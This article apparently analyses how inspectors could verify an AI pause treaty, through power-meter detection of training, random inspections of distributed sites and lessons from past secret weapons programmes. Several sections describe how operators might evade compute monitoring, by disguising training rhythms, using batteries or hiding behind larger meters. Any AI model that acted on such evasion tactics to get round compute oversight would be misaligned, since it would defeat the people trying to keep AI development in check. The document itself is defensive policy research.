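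The rhythm speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested. A test that looks for one fixed frequency therefore soon fails. Kimpson and colleagues instead divide five minutes of readings into overlapping slices of 16 seconds and measure how strong each frequency is in each slice. A program then searches for the path through the slices with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − total steps between frequencies) ÷ number of slices

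Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale relative to the typical level in that slice, and each step is one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. A real training rhythm scores well because it is strong and changes gradually. Random noise may be strong in places, but a path that follows it has to jump around and loses points for each jump.

In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the rhythm drifted moderately, it detected all of the runs, while the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 23%. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

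A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would be too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 such periods, so an innocent site would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many periods and raise an alarm only when it becomes very strong. This reduces the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day.

The researchers also tested eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm of training, and only one worked well. Its most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment on a real chip, training with this disguise also took 93% more compute to bring a model to the same standard. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would progress as if it had about 5,200.

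These results are encouraging but preliminary. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings because they had no measurements from a large data centre, and their experiment on training costs used a tiny model. An operator could also smooth out its power use with batteries. Some companies may do this just to protect the grid, so inspectors might have to put their meter between the batteries and the chips.

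The regular rhythm that the meter detects doesn't always come from training. Companies sometimes process huge batches of requests together, which can produce a similar pattern. Inspectors also can't tell from the rhythm alone how large a training run is, which they would need to know to enforce a limit like MIRI's. They could use a meter to decide when to ask questions, but they would need other evidence to prove a violation.

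Sensors closer to the chips provide more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a very fast sensor around a chip's power cables and identified training with 97% accuracy. In another study, Rahman and Tajdari used measurements from the chips themselves and reached 98%, but accuracy fell to 43–87% when they disguised the hardest cases. The second method also requires inspectors to trust hardware that the operator controls.

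If inspectors can't establish what a site is doing, they could require the owner to switch it off, then check with a power meter that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the most reliable fallback, and it needs little new technology. But the owner would lose all the legal uses of its chips, so governments will probably be more willing to sign an agreement if inspectors can let permitted work continue.

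## Could monitoring catch training spread over many small sites?

Developers can now divide a training run among distant sites that exchange results over the internet, so looking only for giant buildings is not enough. A very large run split this way would probably not stay hidden in the United States, because it would need more than a thousand small sites and inspectors could expose it by finding just one. A run that needs a dozen sites would be much harder to catch.

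MIRI's draft treaty counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, so splitting a training run across sites never exempted it from the treaty's limits. But MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the original rule was hard to enforce. Each site could be small enough to need no registration, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny doing anything forbidden. MIRI has therefore added a limit on the chips' total memory. According to its simulations, a cheater who stayed within the new limit would pay nearly twice as much for a secret frontier-scale run and need five times as many sites. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

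### A small site on its own meter

Even a small site uses a lot of electricity. Parshall took the largest cluster that the draft would leave unregistered, 16 H100s, and worked out what an electricity meter would show. Each chip needs about 1 kilowatt (kW), including its share of the server, and cooling adds roughly 60%:

16 chips × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

An average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so the site uses as much power as 20 households, day and night. A house with that load would stand out immediately. It would probably also need a second air-conditioning unit that ran all winter.

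Average electricity use is less revealing for a business, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. A training site would stand out more for how steady its use is. The load factor, which is average use divided by peak use, measures this. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, and a training site's would be close to 1.

Parshall checked how many ordinary buildings use electricity that steadily. In a sample of 796 buildings with real meter readings, six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, almost none did. If the sample's share held for all of the roughly 490,000 US buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. If the model is right, they would have fewer than ten. They could visit every building in either case. But the sample consisted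 mostly of university and public buildings, all averaging at least 50 kW. That is about twice the load of a 16-chip site, so the share could differ among smaller businesses.

Most of the necessary data already exists. About 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters, which can record use every hour or every 15 minutes. Some utilities already search for smaller loads than this. One in Chelan County, Washington, watched for sustained jumps in use, among other methods, and had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency operations by March 2018. But in nearly all such cases, the customers were stealing power or running a business on a household account, which gave the utility its own reason to look. A laboratory that paid its commercial bill on time would give the utility no such reason, so a regulator would have to order the search.

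Utilities could also look for sites by monitoring the lines that supply whole neighbourhoods. Parshall tested this with recordings from a university campus. On a line carrying about 1,000 kW, ordinary daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kW would often mask a 26 kW site switching on. At night, a 26 kW jump was seven to eight times the usual variation.

The rhythm of training that Kimpson and colleagues look for inside data centres sometimes showed up on these lines too, but Parshall set the detector to raise about one false alarm a day on each line. The United States has roughly 200,000 such lines, so a national system would raise about 6 million false alarms a month. For now, the simpler records from customers' meters are more useful.

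### Sites behind a larger user's meter

A site that shares a meter with a larger business is much harder to find, because the meter records only their combined use. Parshall assumes that such a site could escape notice if the business used at least five times as much electricity as the site. For a 16-chip site, the business would have to average about 128 kW. About 235,000 places in the United States use at least that much.

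This method of hiding works poorly for large sites. A site with 20,000 chips would need an industrial host that uses about 150 megawatts on average, and only around fifty industrial sites in the country use that much. These are refineries, steel mills and similar plants, so inspectors would already know their locations and could visit them all.

For small sites, inspectors would have to choose hosts at random. The number of visits they need depends on how many hidden sites there are to find:

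k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

Here *k* is the number of visits over two years, *N* is the number of possible hosts and *S* is the number of hidden sites. The inspectors choose *g*, the chance they want of finding at least one site, and *d* is the chance that a visit to a host with a hidden site finds it.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, would need about 131 sites running for two years, based on the training-compute formula with about 6% added for the inefficiency of splitting up the work. Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one site, and every visit to a site detects it. Since (1 − 0.95)^(1/131) is about 0.977, they would have to visit about 2.3% of the 235,000 hosts. That is about 5,300 visits in two years, or 2,650 a year.

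Any one site would have a 97.7% chance of escaping these visits, so the chance that all 131 would escape is about 5% (0.977^131). If the whole network were running from the start, inspectors would have an even chance of finding a site within six months.

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so 2,650 visits is realistic. A 99% chance would require about 4,060 visits a year, only about 50% more.

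### Why smaller runs are harder to catch

The number of visits needed rises steeply as runs get smaller, because inspectors have fewer sites to find by chance. For a run with 13 sites, they would have to visit about a fifth of all possible hosts.

| Training run | 16-chip sites | Visits a year if none fail | If half of visits fail | If the meter check also misses sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 48,000 | About 92,000 |
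| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | About 10,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | About 1,000 |

A visit can fail because the inspector does not recognise the equipment. Nobody has measured how often that would happen, and the 50% in the table is only an illustration.

The last column accounts for a second weakness. Parshall's main calculation assumes that a check of meter records would expose every site that used more than a fifth as much electricity as its host. To test this, Parshall added a simulated site to the records of 804 real meters and looked for monthly use that rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. When the results were adjusted to match the mix of US businesses, this simple check missed 17% to 26% of the sites. Inspectors would therefore have to add many smaller businesses to the pool of possible hosts, which roughly doubles the number of visits. Nobody has tested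 a better check.

Inspectors also may not know how large the hidden sites are. To cover every possible size, they would need about 40,000 visits a year for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 800 for 10²⁷, even if every visit succeeded.

The formula treats each visit as an independent chance of success, which may be too optimistic. Parshall points out that an inspector who misses a well-hidden site once will probably miss it again. The same could apply across a whole network if one team built all the sites the same way. In the extreme case, if there were a 50% chance that inspectors could not recognise any of the sites, no number of visits would raise the chance of success above 50%.

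Random visits would do little to enforce MIRI's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a run of that size would fit on one or two 16-chip sites. By the same formula, inspectors would need roughly 90,000 to 110,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding it, even if no visit failed. Inspectors are much more likely to catch the largest violations, which are probably also the most dangerous.

That advantage will shrink as training methods improve. If they improve at the historical rate, inspectors looking for a model that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would go from needing 270 visits a year to needing 24,000 in a little over four years. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50% a year, that increase would take about eleven years.

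*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a similar timescale, based on different reasoning. It warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if developers keep getting better at dividing it among many sites. It is still unclear whether divided training can keep pace with the most advanced models.

### How British Columbia found its electricity thieves

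The closest precedent for a search like this comes from British Columbia, Canada, where illegal cannabis growers in the 2000s ran thousands of powerful lamps on stolen electricity, usually by bypassing their meters. According to *Smart Metering program*, by the provincial utility BC Hydro, more than 60% of growing operations were stealing electricity, which cost the utility's customers about $100 million a year. Parshall estimates that the lamps at a typical site used 20 to 32 kW, about as much as a 16-chip training site.

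BC Hydro began replacing nearly all its customers' meters with smart meters in 2011. It also compared the electricity flowing into each part of the grid with the amount customers' meters recorded there. If a line supplied 1,000 kW but its customers' meters and normal losses accounted for only 970, someone was probably taking the other 30. The comparison showed only which area the electricity was missing from, so ground crews then had to find the illegal wiring, as the Invermere Valley Echo's *BC Hydro downgrades smart meter savings* explains.

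Before the programme, thieves took about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, as much as some 3,700 16-chip sites would use running constantly. BC Hydro expected losses to fall to 175 gigawatt-hours or less by the end of the programme, a cut of about 80%, and later reported a reduction of more than 80%. An opposition politician accused the utility of inventing its theft estimates to justify the cost of the meters. In *Letter from Greg Reimer*, a BC Hydro executive replied that the utility had used three independent methods for its 2006 estimate and that a university study had confirmed the scale of the problem.

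Grid analysis explains only part of the fall in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro didn't start adding data from the grid's own equipment to its search until October 2014. Before then it relied on smart meters and on analysis of individual transformers. Reimer also told the Invermere Valley Echo that some people had stopped stealing because of the new meters and the investigations.

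The comparison also detects only electricity that nobody pays for. If a training site ran behind a factory's meter and the factory paid the bill, the amounts would match and the utility would notice nothing. British Columbia's experience is therefore good evidence that utilities can find loads of this size when someone bypasses the meter, but not when the electricity is metered and paid for, which is the hardest case.

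The growers also adapted to monitoring. According to Reimer, electricity theft rose sharply between 2006 and 2011, after a new law let local governments obtain lists of homes with unusually high consumption. Some growers presumably started stealing power to stay off the lists. Inspectors looking for AI sites should expect owners to react similarly to any single check.

### Who may look at the meters?

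Privacy law could prevent some of these searches. Parshall cites Sacramento's municipal utility as an example of successful detection because it gave police lists of customers who used more than about 3.8 kW on average. But a court has since ordered the programme to end, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). The utility had sent police more than 33,000 tips, although its analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use.

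The court found that the programme violated a state law protecting residents' electricity data, according to Techdirt's *Victory! Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program In Sacramento*. The digital rights group EFF, which helped bring the case, says California utilities may no longer give police such data without evidence to support suspicion of a particular crime. The court rejected a separate claim that the searches violated the state constitution.

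Federal judges have been more permissive about collecting the data. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), an appeals court held that a city carries out a search when it collects smart-meter readings from homes, but that Naperville's search was reasonable.

These cases are about homes, but most plausible places to hide an AI site are businesses, which US law protects less against searches. Parshall notes that inspectors can get administrative warrants to enter businesses. A search for AI sites could also be much less intrusive than Sacramento's, because a 16-chip site uses nearly seven times the utility's electricity threshold. But most of the 235,000 possible hosts would be innocent, and a government would have to persuade them to accept random visits.

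### What if the government is the one cheating?

Parshall's figures are all for the United States, and other countries may have very different numbers of possible hosts. Parshall also assumes that the authorities want to find the sites and can trust the meters. A government with its own covert project might control the electricity company, the records and the hosts, and foreign inspectors would then have little reason to believe the data. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power, which an analysis of the grid would miss in any country.

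MIRI relies on three other measures, which do not depend on electricity records. The first is chip tracking. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the limit, leaving few spare chips for a hidden network. But they think clusters below 100 chips may be "quite difficult" to find. The 131-site run needs only about 2,100 chips in total, well below MIRI's lowest guess for the number that would escape monitoring. Chip tracking is more useful against a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which needs about 21,000 chips.

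MIRI also wants to protect and reward whistleblowers. It argues that a hidden network would need tens of thousands of sites and that its owner could never be sure every technician would keep the secret. This argument is strong for the largest runs if the cheater keeps every site within the memory limit. Parshall estimates that such a run, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would need nearly 34,000 sites. But a cheater who ignored the memory limit would need only 1,313 sites for that run, and only 13 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

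If each site had a 1% chance each year of producing an informant, the chance of at least one informant over two years would be 93% with 131 sites but only 23% with 13. A state could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and punishing anyone who talked.

Finally, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or demand to see sites they suspected. MIRI hopes that evidence at one site would lead inspectors to the rest. They would need such evidence, because closing one of 131 sites would reduce the project's computing power by less than 1%.

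Inspectors could find it difficult to get in quickly if the suspect was the United States or China. Under the draft, an Executive Council approves these inspections. The two countries would be its first members, and they generally have to agree before it acts. Either might therefore be able to delay an inspection on its own territory long enough to empty the building.

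## What have defectors, spies and inspectors revealed about past secret programmes?

A government that cannot trust a rival's electricity records, or inspect its buildings quickly, needs sources who know what is happening inside. Spies and defectors exposed most of the best-known secret weapons programmes of the past century, while routine inspections exposed hardly any. In the seven cases below, outsiders took a median of about six years to confirm what was happening. Outsiders also raised false alarms, one of which helped bring about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human sources are probably the best hope of finding a small covert AI project too, but they will become less useful as AI systems take over the research.

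### The physics papers that stopped appearing

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, but American physicists did not respond to the finding. In 1942 Flerov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

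He was right. The editors of the American journal Physical Review were holding back such papers for fear that German scientists would use them, and published them only in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

Flerov could infer only that there was a secret, but Soviet spies had already reported what it was. Shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, they told Moscow that Britain and the United States were launching huge efforts to build a fission weapon, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. In 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still complaining to the head of the secret police that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory".

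The Americans overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb. Late in 1944, a US intelligence mission called Alsos seized physicists' papers in Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. American forecasters then underestimated the Soviet Union. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and Leslie Groves, who had directed the American project, predicted it would take 20 years. The Soviets first tested a bomb in August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test within a week.

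### Soviet germ weapons

From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union built a large biological weapons research organisation, called Biopreparat, under civilian cover. The CIA blamed weapons research for the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, but for ten years Western governments had little more than suspicions. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek also defected, in 1992, and provided new details.

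Very little of this reached the public at first. According to the National Security Archive, the British privately shared Pasechnik's account with Washington, and President Bush did not raise it when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December. The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik more than three years after he arrived, and noted that the British press had never done so before. A government that learned of a secret AI project might also keep quiet, to protect its source or because it wanted something else from the other side.

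### Iraq, missed and then imagined

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It inspected Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. Some of Iraq's purchases were clues to this work. In March 1990, after a long undercover operation, British customs officers at Heathrow seized electrical parts bound for Iraq that were suitable for triggering a nuclear bomb.

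The scale of Iraq's nuclear programme became clear only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and an Iraqi defector described the enrichment equipment. That June, inspectors photographed some of it leaving a site on trucks while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding this programme. They relied partly on Iraq's purchases of strong aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were centrifuge parts. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that its inspectors had found no sign of a revived programme, and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. Their search afterwards found that Iraq had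 ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets.

An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball had made things worse by telling German intelligence about mobile germ-weapons laboratories. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented them. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of how well intelligence agencies judge nuclear programmes, suggests that Iraq was deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran. Iraq had also misled inspectors before, so few people in Washington believed it when it was telling the truth.

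### Syria, Iran and Libya

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, with North Korean help. American agencies had signs of a joint project in the area by about 2005 but did not know what it was. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, and bombed the reactor that September.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after it was bombed. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria's explanations did not match its paperwork. It claimed that one suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents said it was for acid filtration.

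An Iranian exile group announced in August 2002 that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Baker cites analysts who argue, convincingly in his view, that US intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. Inspectors saw the enrichment plant there in February 2003. In September 2009, Iran declared a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, reportedly because it had learned that Western intelligence agencies already knew about it. Western leaders revealed the plant publicly days later.

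Libya bought its centrifuges from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment programme. Good Authority points out that British and American intelligence watched Khan when he started out as an importer, but still underestimated Pakistan's progress. They were better at detecting his sales to other countries. By 2000 British analysts suspected that he was supplying Libya, and the CIA recruited people inside the network. In October 2003 officials seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Informants in the supply network thus exposed a programme in a country where spies had much less access.

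### How long did it take?

| Programme | Began | First outside warning | Confirmed by outsiders | Years to confirm | Decisive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American atomic bomb | 1940 | 1941 | 1943 | 3 | Soviet spies |
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | Mid-1970s | 1979 | 1989 | About 15 | A defector |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1990 or earlier | 1991 | About 9 | Inspectors with post-war powers, and a defector |
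| Libya's centrifuges | 1995 | 2000 | 2003 | 8 | Informants among the suppliers |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | About 2005 | 2007 | About 6 | Photographs from inside |
| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | About 2 | Intelligence tips and an exile group |
| Iran's Fordow plant | About 2006 | Before 2009 | 2009 | About 3 | Western intelligence |

Outsiders found Iran's plant at Natanz within about two years of the start of construction, but Iran later admitted that it had been working on centrifuges since 1985. The large plant was discovered much faster than the research behind it, which suggests that a small AI laboratory would be hard to find.

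Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the site in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. Inspectors were better at catching lies about places they could visit. In North Korea they worked out from early inspections that the government had processed more plutonium than it claimed. But visits don't always expose a lie. When American scientists went to Israel's Dimona reactor in 1961, the director told them its purpose was to gain experience towards nuclear power, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*.

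Since 1997 many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA investigate undeclared locations. Baker knows of no major failure under it, but hardly any state is known to have attempted a secret weapons programme while bound by one.

Programmes that nobody ever exposed are missing from the table. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and announced this only in 1993. Other governments had long suspected the programme, but they might never have learned how far it got if the president had said nothing. Six years is therefore probably too low an estimate for secret programmes in general, and nobody can say by how much.

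False alarms are common too. *Misunderestimation* (2006) examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and found that the United States had overestimated their programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* found that American, British and West German analysts assessing India and Argentina tended to exaggerate only when they expected an arms race. The United States and China already see each other as rivals in AI, so there is a real risk that each will exaggerate the other's programmes.

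The same study found that more information about a state's intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate. British analysts knew by the 1960s that India could build a bomb. In 1969 they promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test, though they admitted that India could prepare a mere demonstration in secret. India exploded a device underground in May 1974, and the ministers got no such warning. The analysts knew what India could do but missed its decision to do it. Someone who knows where a state's AI chips are could likewise miss a decision to use them for a covert project.

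### Which clues carry over to AI?

Flerov's clue, the absence of published research, is weaker now. Physicists in 1940 normally published their results, so silence was strange, but the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. A sudden change would be more informative, for example if a university group that published every month stopped publishing while its members stayed in the same city.

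Software could help detect such changes. The IAEA has a system that collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day and ranks them by relevance for analysts to check. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission.

Experts who leave their usual jobs can also be a clue. The Pentagon's planned Constellation system was meant to combine many kinds of data, including the whereabouts of nuclear engineers who had stopped teaching before retirement age, according to Law in Action's *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors track where former AI researchers work. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists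 in peaceful jobs. Paying experts to do harmless work also makes it easier to notice when one of them leaves.

Of the clues to past secret programmes, unusual purchases are the most useful for detecting covert AI projects. Iraq, Syria and Libya all left traces with foreign suppliers, and a covert AI project that needed new chips would probably do the same. But so many ordinary businesses already buy smuggled chips that a covert project's purchases would be hard to pick out.

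IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain them. AI leaves no similar trace, so if the owners of a secret data centre removed the machines before inspectors arrived, swabbing the walls would reveal nothing. The difference is smaller when searching from a distance, because nobody had deployed a robust environmental system for finding secret nuclear programmes either, according to *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*.

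Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors in Iraq could destroy the enrichment equipment, but a state that gave up a model's weights could keep another copy. Copying can also help investigators. Pasechnik could bring Britain mainly what he remembered, whereas someone leaving an AI project might take its code, its records or even the model. Documents can be forged, as the Niger papers were, and AI makes forgery easier. A stolen model would be harder to fake, because investigators could run it and see whether it was better than anything its owner had declared.

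Speed is the greatest difference. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) says that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a six-year delay would cover three to twelve cycles. Detection after six years might be soon enough to catch a project that needs more than a decade, like the one in Plan A, but it would be much too late for a project that started with AI already able to do most of the research.

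### How many people would investigators have to watch?

If people still do the important work, the number of people doing it is small. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. It based this on the credits for six major models, which range from 168 names for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and list 2,708 people in total. Scher and colleagues rounded that total up generously because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish full lists.

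Their estimate that the critical group is "likely numbering in the hundreds" is less well supported. They call it a common belief and cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Luan was talking about people he would put in charge, a narrower group than those who could help a secret project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses a wider definition and estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers.

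Intelligence agencies could follow a few hundred people closely. If several dozen of them left their jobs within a year and nobody could say where they had gone, that would be strong evidence of a secret project. Scher also expects a legal ban to discourage most other researchers, and guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. But a state's own ban would not deter it from ordering its scientists to continue.

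Automated research undermines all of this. A project that needs 300 experts now might later need only 20 people to look after the machines, and none of them would have to be well known. Scher argues that once AI can do the research, a covert project needs only computing power. He sees an advantage in the change, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But inspectors can monitor only the systems running on chips they know about.

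### Combining weak clues

Each of these clues can have an innocent explanation. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to work out how much a clue should change someone's mind:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if there is a secret project ÷ chance of the clue if there is none)

In an invented example, an agency watches 1,000 research groups, ten of which are secretly working on a forbidden model. Of those ten, 90% stop publishing. The IAEA aims for about the same reliability in detecting significant diversions of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). But 10% of the innocent groups also stop publishing, perhaps because they ran out of money or joined a company.

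Suppose 10 of 1,000 groups are hiding a project, and nine of those 10 go quiet, as do 99 of the 990 innocent groups. Only 9 of the 108 quiet groups, or about 8%, are hiding a project. An analyst who accused every quiet group would be wrong 11 times out of 12, even though the clue is fairly reliable, because innocent groups are so much more common.

Suppose one quiet group also buys computing equipment through an obscure middleman, as 60% of secret projects do but only 5% of innocent groups. Secret projects are twelve times as likely to do this, so with this second clue, odds of 1 to 11 that the group is running one become 12 to 11, a probability of about 52%.

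This holds only if the clues are independent. A group that has joined a secretive company might stop publishing and use a middleman for the same harmless reason. If 30% of innocent quiet groups buy equipment through a middleman, the second clue only doubles the odds, and the probability is about 15%.

American analysts made both kinds of mistake over Iraq. They treated its aluminium tubes as strong evidence that it was making centrifuges, but a country making rockets was about as likely to have them, so the tubes should hardly have changed the odds. They also counted several reports that all came from one liar as separate evidence, when together they were worth no more than one report.

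### Would insiders talk?

Scher compared 28 ways of verifying limits on AI research and concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against covert projects. But Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens and ran for about 15 years before any of its staff defected. That is one defection in 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a hidden AI laboratory with 500 staff would last between 30 and 60 years before anyone defected. A large staff clearly does not guarantee a leak, though a single defection is weak evidence and few states control their borders as the Soviet Union did.

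Insiders have good reason to fear speaking out. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

MIRI's draft treaty tries to protect informants. It would forbid governments to punish them or their families, void any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting, and require member states to offer asylum and safe travel. IAEA agreements contain no such protection. There are precedents for offering asylum to people with useful secrets, such as a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Such protection would most help people who can leave their country, but a careful government would not let its key researchers travel.

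Money might persuade others to come forward. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of the draft treaty because governments might see a reward as payment to citizens for betraying their country.

Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent abuse. That person's presence would make it much riskier for the researcher to answer honestly. Interviews might still work, because people can give a project away by accident, as Baker and colleagues note. The interviewers would have to know the subject well, but inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén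 and colleagues, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Can a machine tell who is lying?

No existing lie detector is reliable enough to establish whether a source is telling the truth. A polygraph records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and sweating while someone answers questions, on the theory that lying changes them. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) reports a scientific consensus that the polygraph's accuracy is close to chance under rigorous conditions. In a 2007 study, voice analysis identified only 15% of the people who were lying.

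The US National Research Council was slightly more favourable to polygraphs in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It found that they performed well above chance, though far from perfectly, on questions about a specific incident, but it advised against relying on them to screen employees. It gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A fairly accurate test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. If the test were lenient enough to fail only about 40 loyal employees, eight of the ten spies would pass.

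Plan A counts on much better lie detectors by 2040. Until they exist, Scher suggests using even weak tests to decide where to investigate further. On the Council's figures, about 199 of every 200 people who failed the stricter test would be innocent, so investigators would need to check suspects' travel, payments and computer records before accusing anyone.

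## What can be done once a covert project is suspected?

A government that suspects a covert AI project can ask for an explanation, demand an inspection, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or bomb it. These measures help little once the project has a finished model, because its owners can copy the model and hide the copies. Researchers disagree about which threats would deter cheating without starting a war, and their proposals have not yet been put into practice. As of December 2026, the United States and China have agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not published any limit that either could check the other is following.

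### When does cheating pay?

Parshall borrows a rule for this from *Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 book on verification by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. A rational government cheats if it expects to win more than it expects to lose:

chance of detection × penalty < (1 − chance of detection) × gain

Rearranging this gives the level of detection below which cheating pays:

chance of detection < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

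Suppose a government values a modest lead in AI at 5 units, and discovery would cost it 10 units in sanctions and lost trade. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or 33%, so inspectors who catch two cheats in five can deter it. If the government instead thinks superintelligence would put it ahead of every rival for good, and values that at 500 units, the threshold rises to 500 ÷ (500 + 10), or 98%, and inspectors who miss one cheat in twenty can't deter it.

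The gain in this rule is the gain the cheat expects. A ruler who believes superintelligence would kill everyone, including its owners, sees nothing to gain by building it in secret. An agreement like MIRI's would therefore be easiest to enforce against governments that share MIRI's fears, and hardest against one that dismissed the danger and expected to benefit from superintelligence.

At least in theory, inspectors can raise their chance of success with a tolerable amount of extra effort. The table combines the rule with Parshall's estimates of how many random visits are needed to find a training run split among hidden American sites of unknown size.

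| Gain compared with penalty | Detection needed | Visits a year, 10²⁵ FLOP run | Visits a year, 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 90% | 33,000 | 5,350 |
| 19 times | 95% | 40,000 | 6,750 |
| 99 times | 99% | 53,000 | 9,780 |

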